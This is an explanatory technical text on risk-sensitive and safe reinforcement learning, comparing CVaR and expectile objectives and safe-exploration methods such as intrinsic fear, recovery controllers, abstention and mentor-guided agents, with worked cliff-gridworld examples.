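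A model that gives every policy the right distribution of returns supports planning with any risk measure. Since matching whole distributions is impractical, Kastner and colleagues let the designer choose which statistics to match. They compared models that match only the mean return with models that also match the mean square, which together with the mean determines the variance. They trained 20 models of each kind and used them to plan policies that maximize the average of the worst half of returns. The models that matched both statistics led to better policies on two grids and on Windy Cliffs, a task where each step has a 1/3 chance of going in a random direction, a fall gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives 1.

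Their guarantee doesn't cover this test, because the mean and variance don't determine CVaR. A gamble that returns −23 with probability 0.95 and 77 otherwise has the same mean and variance as the short route with a 5% chance of a fall. The worst 10% of returns average −23 for the gamble and −63 for the short route. The results show that two statistics can be a useful approximation, but a designer who cares about rare falls can't rely on them.

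### Risk over the whole episode or at every step

The static approach applies a risk measure once, to the total return of an episode. The dynamic approach applies it at every step, to the next reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state. The two approaches give the same value when the measure is the average, but they can give very different values when it is CVaR.

Suppose an agent makes two crossings, each with an independent 10% chance of an accident that carries a penalty of 100. The total penalty is 200 in 1% of episodes, 100 in 18%, and zero in the rest. The static CVaR at the 10% level is the average over the worst 10% of episodes, which is 110. Dynamic CVaR at the same level assigns each crossing a risk-adjusted penalty of 100, because the worst 10% of its outcomes are all accidents, so the total is 200. The agent then plans as if both accidents were certain, although both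 happen in only 1% of episodes. This becomes more extreme on longer routes.

Static risk is easier to interpret, but the best action under it can depend on what has already happened. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of losing 50, and must then choose between a certain loss of 4 and a 3% chance of losing 100. The best policy for the worst 10% of episodes is to gamble if the agent has lost the 50 and to take the certain loss if it hasn't. An agent that has lost the 50 is already in one of the worst episodes. The objective is a plain average over those episodes, and the gamble loses 3 on average, which is less than the certain loss of 4. A table with one entry per cell and action can't represent this policy, because the agent makes the choice in the same cell whether or not it has lost the 50.

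Kastner and colleagues note that learning policies that depend on the full history is infeasible in general, so in practice researchers settle for policies that depend only on the current state. Under dynamic risk, some policy of this kind is optimal. The values also satisfy a step-by-step equation like the one behind Q-learning, which makes TD methods possible.

### An actor-critic method on a slippery cliff

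*Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* develops two such methods. An actor-critic method stores a policy (the actor) separately from its value estimates (the critic). The procedure is as follows:

1. The agent acts according to its policy and stores each transition in a memory.
2. The learner draws a batch of stored transitions and calculates their targets. As in Expected SARSA, it averages the next state's values over the policy's action probabilities.
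3. The critic updates its estimates with a rule that favours bad outcomes.
4. The actor makes actions more likely if their estimated value is above the average for that state.

In the expectile version, Exp-AC, the critic uses the ordinary TD update but multiplies the gap between the target and the estimate by 1 − α when the target is below the estimate and by α when it is above. At α = 0.05, the estimate for the short route with a 5% chance of a fall settles at −63. At that value, 95% of the targets raise the estimate slightly and 5% lower it by 19 times as much, so the two effects cancel.

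The CVaR version, CVaR-AC, needs two estimates for every action. One is the quantile, which moves down by a fixed amount when the target is below it and up by a smaller one when the target is above. The other is CVaR, which moves towards

quantile − (shortfall of the target below the quantile) / α.

The quantile has to learn faster than CVaR, since CVaR depends on it.

Both methods apply the risk measure only to randomness in the environment and take a plain average over the agent's own random choices. Treating exploration as a risk might discourage the agent from exploring. Moves never slip on the textbook cliff, so the risk measure would have no effect there, and the final policies would follow the edge as Q-learning's does.

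The cliff task in the experiment includes random slips. In the row beside the cliff, each sideways move has a 20% chance of causing a fall. In six columns of the middle row, a sideways move has a 10% chance of sliding the agent down to the row beside the cliff. A fall carries a penalty of 100 and ends the episode. With this layout, the middle row is the best route on average, while the cautious route goes further up.

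Under these rules, only sideways moves slip, so an agent that slides down can safely step straight back up, and a slide adds only a step or two. With about 0.6 slides per crossing, the middle row is still better on average than a detour of two extra steps. But CVaR at α = 0.1 counts only the worst 10% of outcomes for each sideways move, which are all slides, so the agent plans as if it would slide every time. The expectile at α = 0.05 gives a slide a weight of about 68%. Either measure makes the detour the better route. If the agent instead measured CVaR once over the whole episode, and each slide also carried it forward, the worst 10% of crossings would average about 2.2 slides, and the two routes would be almost equally good.

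The researchers compared Exp-AC and CVaR-AC, at these two levels, with Exp-PPO, an expectile method from 2024. At intervals during training, they sampled ten episodes and counted those in which the agent took the cautious route, then averaged the counts over ten training runs. All three methods learned to take this route, but Exp-AC and CVaR-AC learned it faster than Exp-PPO. The researchers attribute their speed to reusing stored transitions, whereas Exp-PPO discards its data after each policy update. An earlier CVaR method generally performed poorly.

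The ranking is weak evidence about falls because it measures which route the agent takes, and an agent can follow either route on this grid without falling. The ranking also depends on tuning. The researchers selected the learning rates separately for each method, and the policy's learning rate was ten times as high for Exp-AC as for CVaR-AC.

### Learning from a small tail

An agent that maximises CVaR at 1% learns mostly from one episode in a hundred, which adds noise to the usual sampling error for rare events. The CVaR-AC update is an example. For the short route with a 5% chance of a fall and α = 0.1, the quantile is −13, so a safe crossing gives a CVaR target of −13 and a fall gives −13 − 100/0.1 = −1,013. These targets average −63, which is the correct CVaR, but their standard deviation is about 218, ten times that of the returns.

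In a simulated options-trading task, Kastner and colleagues found that after only 10,000 steps of experience, adding a learned model helped an existing method most at the most cautious settings. They argue that learning needs more samples at those settings. In *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, both new methods did worse on two larger control tasks when α was too small, possibly because strong risk aversion discouraged exploration. The researchers chose much milder values of α for those tasks, 0.3 or 0.4 for the expectile and 0.9 for CVaR.

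A risk measure also can't give weight to falls that the agent hasn't had. After 20 crossings of the short route, there is a 36% chance that the agent has never fallen. In that case, every return it has seen is −13, so the average, quantiles, CVaR and expectiles of those returns are also −13, and all of them favour the short route. The κ methods share this limitation. Even the caution in Chen's risk-neutral task took a lot of experience to learn. A Q-learning agent learned nearly the right values after 500,000 simulated episodes in which it moved at random half the time.

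### Raising the penalty instead

For a single kind of accident, a larger penalty can do the same job with much less machinery. If the short route has a probability p of a fall, and p is no greater than the CVaR level τ, its CVaR is

−13 − (100/τ) × p.

If the chance of a fall is at most τ, the short route's CVaR at level τ equals its average return with a fall penalty of 100/τ instead of 100. Using CVaR at 10% therefore leads to the same choice as using the average with a penalty of 1,000, and both reject the short route if the chance of a fall is above 0.4%. The designer can leave the learning method unchanged and set the penalty by deciding how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid one fall.

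CVaR and a larger penalty for falling lead to different choices once falls become common. At a level of 10%, CVaR is −113 for any route with at least a 10% chance of a fall, so the agent has no reason to prefer a 20% chance to a 40% chance. With a larger penalty, it would still prefer the 20% chance. This matters if every available route is dangerous.

CVaR, on the other hand, covers bad outcomes that the designer didn't single out. On the slippery cliff just described, a larger penalty for falling would not move a trained risk-neutral agent from the middle row to the cautious route, since it can avoid falling on both. Only the number of steps varies, and CVaR accounts for that because it is calculated from the whole return.

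Neither change makes ordinary Q-learning leave the edge of the textbook cliff, though SARSA and Expected SARSA do respond to a larger penalty.

A larger penalty can encourage gambling when the agent has no safe option. In another of Chen's tasks, the agent either loses 16 for certain on each step or gambles, gaining 30 with probability 0.4 and losing 50 otherwise. The gamble is worse on average, and reaching zero has a value of −100,000. Yet the best risk-neutral policy gambles in the 16 positions nearest zero. From there, the certain loss would take the agent to zero on the next step, while winning the gamble would postpone the penalty. Discounting makes a later penalty count for less, so the agent gains more by postponing a larger one.

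## Avoiding catastrophe while still learning

A cautious objective changes how the agent responds to a danger it has already encountered. Unless someone tells the agent where the danger is, it can only find out by falling.

### Why an uninformed learner has to fall

On the textbook cliff, a Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero has to fall at least once from the start and from each of the ten edge cells before it can settle on the edge route. Until the agent tries a move into the cliff, that move keeps its initial value of zero, which is higher than the values learned for harmless moves.

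A small step size can considerably increase the number of falls. In column 5, the entry for the best move settles at −7, and a greedy agent steps off the cliff as long as the entry for moving down is above −7. The target after a fall is about −113, so at α = 0.01 the first fall lowers the entry for moving down only to about −1.1, and it takes seven falls to bring it below −7.

| Step size α | Fewest falls from column 5 | Fewest falls from all eleven cells |
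|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 12 or 13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | about 80 |
| 0.001 | 64 | about 720 |

Falls caused by random exploration count towards these totals.

Starting the whole table at a low value such as −200 doesn't solve the problem. Without discounting, the target for an ordinary step is then −201, so a move the agent has tried still gets a lower value than one it hasn't. Until the agent first reaches the goal, it behaves exactly as it would with a table of zeros. After that it tends to repeat the route it knows, which prevents some later falls.

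The κ methods and the risk-sensitive methods also require these first falls. Suppose the three harmless moves in column 5 have entries of −1 and the entry for the fatal move, down, is still 0. With κ = 0.1, Q(κ) treats the fatal move as the best one and values the cell at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1.

No update rule can get round this. On a second grid where the cliff cells are ordinary floor, the best route would run straight along the bottom row and take 11 steps instead of 13. Until the agent steps onto one of those cells, its experience is the same on both grids. An agent that explores enough to find the shortcut on the second grid will therefore also fall off the cliff on the first. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) discusses an extreme version, the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions has unlimited positive reward, the other has unlimited negative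 reward, and an agent with no further information can only guess which is which.

### Exploration where mistakes are permanent

On the grids, a fall gives a reward of −100 and the agent continues. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider environments where some mistakes cannot be undone. They study "asymptotically optimal" agents, whose expected future reward approaches the best achievable from their current situation in any environment a computer program could generate. This standard is lenient. An agent in an inescapable trap meets it, because nothing better is available there.

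Even so, they prove that, with probability 1, such an agent will eventually either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

The proof depends on showing that the agent has to try everything. Suppose it tries some course of action a hundred times and then gives it up for good. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but the 101st try there would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would fall short of the optimum in that environment, so an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every environment has to repeat every course of action endlessly, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If one course of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

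The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found such reward could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues note that three asymptotically optimal agents from the literature try everything even without this assumption.

The result gives no timetable, and it doesn't apply to every learner. A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, may decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 unless a hidden change has raised its reward to 1. After one late failure, the agent assigns a probability of 102/103 to the change never coming. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent sticks with the safe action and can't find out whether that is a mistake.

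An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by giving up the guarantee of doing well in every environment. The methods below do this by giving the agent knowledge that rules out some environments, or by letting someone else take the risks.

### Learning to fear the approach

The least demanding method doesn't require knowing in advance where the dangerous states are. It doesn't prevent the agent's first falls, but it is designed to help the agent learn as much as possible from them and remember what it learned.

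A table keeps its estimate for a fatal move until the agent makes that move again, so forgetting is a minor problem. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, so training on one state can change the estimates for others. It usually trains on a memory of recent transitions. If the memory holds 10,000 transitions and the agent falls once every 1,000 steps, about ten of them are falls. Once the agent improves to one fall every 100,000 steps, the memory contains no falls about 90% of the time. The network's estimates for dangerous states can then drift until the agent returns to them.

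Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues described this cycle in 2016, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. Their remedy is a second network that estimates the probability F(s′) that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It trains on two separate memories, one of states that came shortly before a catastrophe and one of states that didn't, so the rare dangerous examples aren't crowded out. The Q-learning target becomes

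r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − w × F(s′),

where the weight w sets the strength of the fear. On the textbook cliff, a penalty above 0.2 for each of the ten edge cells would outweigh the two steps that the edge route saves. Even Q-learning would then learn the middle row.

The penalty can lower the final return, but only by a limited amount. If the best policy spends a fraction ε of its time in states the network flags as dangerous, a penalty of weight w lowers its average score per step by at most w × ε. The policy the agent learns must score at least as well as this one when the penalty is included, so its true average reward is at most w × ε below the best. If the network flags harmless states that every good route crosses, ε is large and the guarantee is weak. If it fails to recognise a dangerous state, the agent has no more protection there than an ordinary Q-learner.

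Lipton and colleagues reported that agents with the fear network solved small tasks on which ordinary deep Q-networks kept failing, and did better on several Atari games. The designer must be able to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened and must choose how many steps before it count as dangerous.

### Learning only from safe moves

To prevent the first fall as well, the designer can choose the agent's moves during training. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) collect all the experience with a behaviour policy π_b that stays within a set of safe states. This policy needs enough randomness to try a variety of safe moves, but it doesn't have to be good at the task. The designer can write it by hand or fit it to a dataset of safe trajectories.

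Ordinary Q-learning could use the same data, but its target takes the maximum over all actions, including those that never appear in the data. The new target penalises departures from the behaviour policy. It has the closed form

r + γ λ ln Σ π̃_b(a | s′) exp(Q(s′, a)/λ),

where the sum runs over the actions a. The policy π̃_b is π_b with a very small share η of random choice mixed in, which keeps every probability above zero. It appears only in the calculation, and the agent never acts on it. A large λ keeps the value close to the behaviour policy's average, while a small one brings it closer to the maximum. After training, the final policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to π̃_b(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

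Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid with holes. The data came from a hand-written behaviour policy that never chose a move into a hole. Over five runs, both their method and ordinary Q-learning learned policies that did better than the behaviour policy, but their method learned faster and varied less between runs.

FrozenLake gives a reward of 1 at the goal and no penalty for a hole. Untried moves into holes keep a Q-value of zero, which is the lowest value on that grid but would be the highest on the cliff. Suppose the behaviour policy in column 5 chooses right, up and left equally often and never down, with η = 0.01 and λ = 1. If the Q-values for the safe moves are −7, −9 and −9 and the Q-value for down is still 0, the formula for the final policy assigns a probability of about 87% to moving down.

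A low starting value would fix this, although it didn't help the ordinary learner. It would work here because the behaviour policy chooses the training moves without using the table. The entries for the safe moves rise to their correct values as the behaviour policy reaches the goal, and the entry for moving down stays at its starting value of −200.

The second test was CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. The episode fails if the pole tilts by more than 12°, and Lim and colleagues counted anything above 9° as unsafe. Their method learned stably in most settings, and its best policies kept the pole closer to upright than the other methods' best policies did. It did poorly in the two most restricted settings, which the researchers attribute to an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy. Some competing methods did better there by extrapolating beyond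 the data.

Lim and colleagues assume that no falls occur during training and don't report a count. They acknowledge that a policy fitted to safe data may still assign some probability to unsafe moves, so they train only on the stored data and don't let such a policy act.

If the designer's idea of safety is wrong, the behaviour policy falls during training, and nothing in the method stops it from falling again. If the designer leaves out a useful move, the method will probably never recommend it. On a slippery cliff, excluding the move down isn't enough, because a move to the right can also end in a fall.

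### Switching to a cautious policy

A behaviour policy that never changes limits what the agent can discover. Another approach lets the agent act for itself and hands control to a cautious policy when the risk becomes too great. In Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the cautious policy, or prior, might come from an imperfect simulator or from old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, also learns a model of the environment that estimates its own uncertainty. Before each step, it does the following:

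1. The agent's current policy proposes an action.
2. The algorithm estimates the future cost of taking that action and then following the prior, and adds an extra charge wherever the model is uncertain.
3. It adds the cost already incurred in this episode.
4. If the total is below a set budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior takes over.

Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05. If the cost so far is 0.01 and the estimate for the proposed action is 0.03, the agent takes that action. If the estimate is 0.06, the agent takes an action from the prior instead.

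The agent plans its policy inside the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions freely. In the model, an episode ends whenever the prior would have to step in, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior would have collected. This encourages the agent to look for routes that do better than the prior without requiring it to step in. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads the agent to collect the data it needs to show that more actions are safe.

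Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy stays within the budget in every training episode, and that its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The budget applies to the expected cost, so it doesn't rule out falls. Ignoring discounting, a budget of 0.05 permits a fall in one episode in twenty.

In five simulated tasks where the prior came from a simulator with the wrong physics, SOOPER kept the measured average cost within the limit throughout training. Its final reward was at least as high as that of every other method that stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a target behind three tyres. Over five runs, the average cost again stayed within the limit, and the final reward was roughly twice the prior's.

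The proof assumes that the model's initial set of plausible environments includes the true one, and that the prior policy is safe in all of them. If the model is overconfident, the algorithm can switch to the prior policy too late, and that policy may be no safer than the agent's. An overly cautious prior policy does less harm, because the algorithm uses it less often as the model becomes more certain, and the agent can learn to do better.

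### Recovering before a fall

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler switch for robots learning to walk or run. The designer defines a safe region around a normal posture, such as standing upright. When the robot leaves the region, a ready-made recovery controller takes over and brings it back. The region grows during training, gradually giving the robot more freedom.

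These interventions can corrupt what the agent learns. Suppose an agent in column 5 of the cliff chooses to move down, but a controller moves it up instead. If the agent records the result under "down", its value for that move settles at −9, the same as for moving up. This value is correct as long as the controller stays on, but without the controller the true value is −113.

SafeExplorer modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. Its policy update uses only the actions that the agent chose inside the safe region, but the rewards come from the whole run. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased gradient for the return of the agent and controller together. Importance sampling, the usual correction, divides by the probability that the other policy would choose the action, so it is undefined for a deterministic controller with continuous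 actions.

A separate term teaches the agent to imitate the controller, but only when the recovery succeeded.

Over ten runs in each of three simulations, the number of falls during training was lower than PPO's by the following factors:

| Simulated robot | PPO's falls for every SafeExplorer fall | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 255 | equal to or better than PPO's |
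| Ant, a four-legged walker | 43 | equal to or better than PPO's |
| Unitree Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot | 21 | equal to or better than PPO's |

The ratios don't show whether the remaining falls would be acceptable on a real machine. If PPO fell 10,000 times, a 21-fold reduction would still leave about 480 falls. Daneshmand and colleagues don't claim that the method is ready for hardware, since training from scratch also takes far more experience than a real robot can easily collect.

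The recovery controller was unreliable on Ant, where 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah. SafeExplorer still reached the target reward in all ten runs, while the five competing methods never did. Restricting the update to the agent's own actions seems to have helped, because a version without that restriction reached the target in only two of ten runs.

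A poorly drawn safe region could do more damage than an imperfect controller. The controller takes over too late if the region includes postures from which the robot can't recover, and the agent gets little practice in the movements it has to learn if the region is too small. Daneshmand and colleagues expect the controller to stay on after training, so a designer who removes it can't count on the same results. The fall counts also leave out any falls from training the controller itself. If someone trained it by trial and error on the same kind of robot, those falls belong in the total.

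### Doing nothing when the situation is unfamiliar

Some agents can safely do nothing. Liaw and Plaut study a task in which the agent sees a new situation in each round and either commits to an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the reward can be arbitrarily low. The rounds are separate, so there is no path to plan.

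The agent knows one familiar situation in which committing has a positive reward, and it knows that this reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation. With L = 2, the reward can't be less than −0.2 at a distance of 0.1, but it could be as low as −100 at a distance of 50. The agent can therefore experiment nearby, where the worst possible loss is small, and work outwards.

Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent must account for this distance. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, any algorithm that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm commits only within a trusted region, and only where the evidence doesn't show that committing is harmful. Its average loss per round, relative to always choosing correctly, shrinks to zero for any fixed distribution of situations. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the number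 of features describing a situation grows.

They also show that caution can't succeed if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose there are T rounds, all at distance T from the familiar case, and committing is equally likely to always give 1 or always give 1 − LT. An agent that ever commits has an expected loss of at least (LT − 1)/2, and one that never commits has an expected loss of at least T/2. Either way, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

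Puddle world fits these assumptions better than the cliff does. In Sutton's puddle world, the penalty rises by 400 per unit of depth, so a move of 0.05 can add at most 20 to it. The agent can therefore detect a puddle from a shallow step, with a limited penalty. On the cliff, the reward changes from −1 to −100 between neighbouring cells, so L would have to be at least 99 per cell. With L that large, the agent cannot infer from a safe cell whether the one beside it is safe. Neither task lets the agent abstain without penalty, since every step is penalised and the agent has to keep moving to reach the goal.

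If the designer sets L too low, the agent will experiment where it shouldn't. With a true rate of 1,000 instead of 2, the worst loss at a distance of 0.1 is about 100 instead of 0.2. The approach also fails if abstaining is dangerous, as it would be for a helicopter in the air.

### Asking a mentor

A mentor can teach the agent about situations where caution alone would leave it stuck. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor, who may be a person or an existing safe policy. Mentee is more likely to ask the mentor to choose the next action when it expects to learn more from watching. Because it can learn only a finite amount, the probability that it asks falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

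Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 6.7% of its steps.

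Alternatively, the agent could act freely while the mentor vetoes dangerous moves. Cohen and colleagues prefer this arrangement when the mentor can recognise the danger in time. In a complex environment, though, a mentor may never perform a disastrous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but still fail to see the harm when the agent begins it.

Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it acts on its own, it maximises the average reward over the environments it considers possible, and a wrong belief could still lead it into a trap. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this with an agent that collects its world models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

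For example, suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last predicts that an untried action would end all reward. At β = 0.8 the agent keeps the first two models and may take the action. At β = 0.95 it keeps all three and avoids it.

The agent decides whether to ask its mentor for help by drawing one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It asks for help if, in these models, the mentor would score higher than the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever every option has a worst-case value of zero.

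Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent is unlikely to cause anything that has never happened before, provided the event is simple enough for one of its models to detect. For each such event, the agent's set of models includes a copy of the true environment in which the event ends all reward. As long as the event hasn't happened, the agent's experience can't separate the copy from the original. If the copy started with probability q, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

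(1 − β) / q.

The designer doesn't have to describe the catastrophe or even think of it, but the agent must be extremely pessimistic. If q is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be no more than one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period under the mentor's control before the agent takes over would make the true model much more probable, and the copy along with it.

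The guarantee also covers good events. On the cliff, reaching the goal for the first time is unprecedented, so a very pessimistic agent would probably leave that to the mentor. The agent can still improve on what it has seen. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other, and the agent learns to choose the better one more often.

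As with Mentee, the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its requests for help become rarer. Cohen and Hutter's agent is an ideal that can't be computed in general, and they tested no practical version. The safety result also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models. It doesn't cover actions the mentor chooses, so a mentor who doesn't know about the cliff can lead the agent off it.

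### How the methods compare

| Method | Falls during training | Final return | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear | the agent has to fall before it can learn to fear | little loss if good policies seldom enter feared states | how to recognise a catastrophe afterwards |
| Lim and colleagues: safe behaviour policy | none, by assumption | better than the behaviour policy on FrozenLake, poor with an imperfect policy | a varied policy that stays in safe states |
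| Wendl and colleagues: cautious prior | average cost within a budget | about twice the prior's reward on a real car | a safe policy and a model with honest uncertainty |
| Daneshmand and colleagues: recovery controller | 21 to 255 times fewer than PPO in simulation | equal to or better than PPO's | a safe region and a way back into it |
| Liaw and Plaut: abstention | limits the expected loss | average loss per round approaches zero | a safe way to do nothing and how fast rewards can change |
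| Cohen and colleagues: Mentee | exploration is as safe as the mentor | at least the mentor's, eventually | a trustworthy mentor |
| Cohen and Hutter: pessimistic agent | a new kind of catastrophe is unlikely if β is high enough | at least the mentor's, eventually | a trustworthy mentor and a set of models that includes the truth |

The table's column on falls mixes counts, averages, assumptions and proofs, so readers can't use it to rank the methods. Only the SafeExplorer entry gives the number of falls relative to an ordinary learner's.

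SafeExplorer's ratios don't apply to the cliff task. A robot usually loses its balance gradually, which gives a controller time to act, while an agent on the edge row is one move from a fall. A recovery rule for the textbook grid could make the agent move up whenever it is at the start or in an edge cell above the cliff. The agent would never fall, and it would learn a route with a return of −15, two points below the best. But writing that rule requires knowing where the cliff is, and anyone who knew that could just as easily write down the route. Recovery controllers are more useful when recovering is much easier than doing the task well, as it is for a robot that can regain its balance but hasn't yet learned to run.
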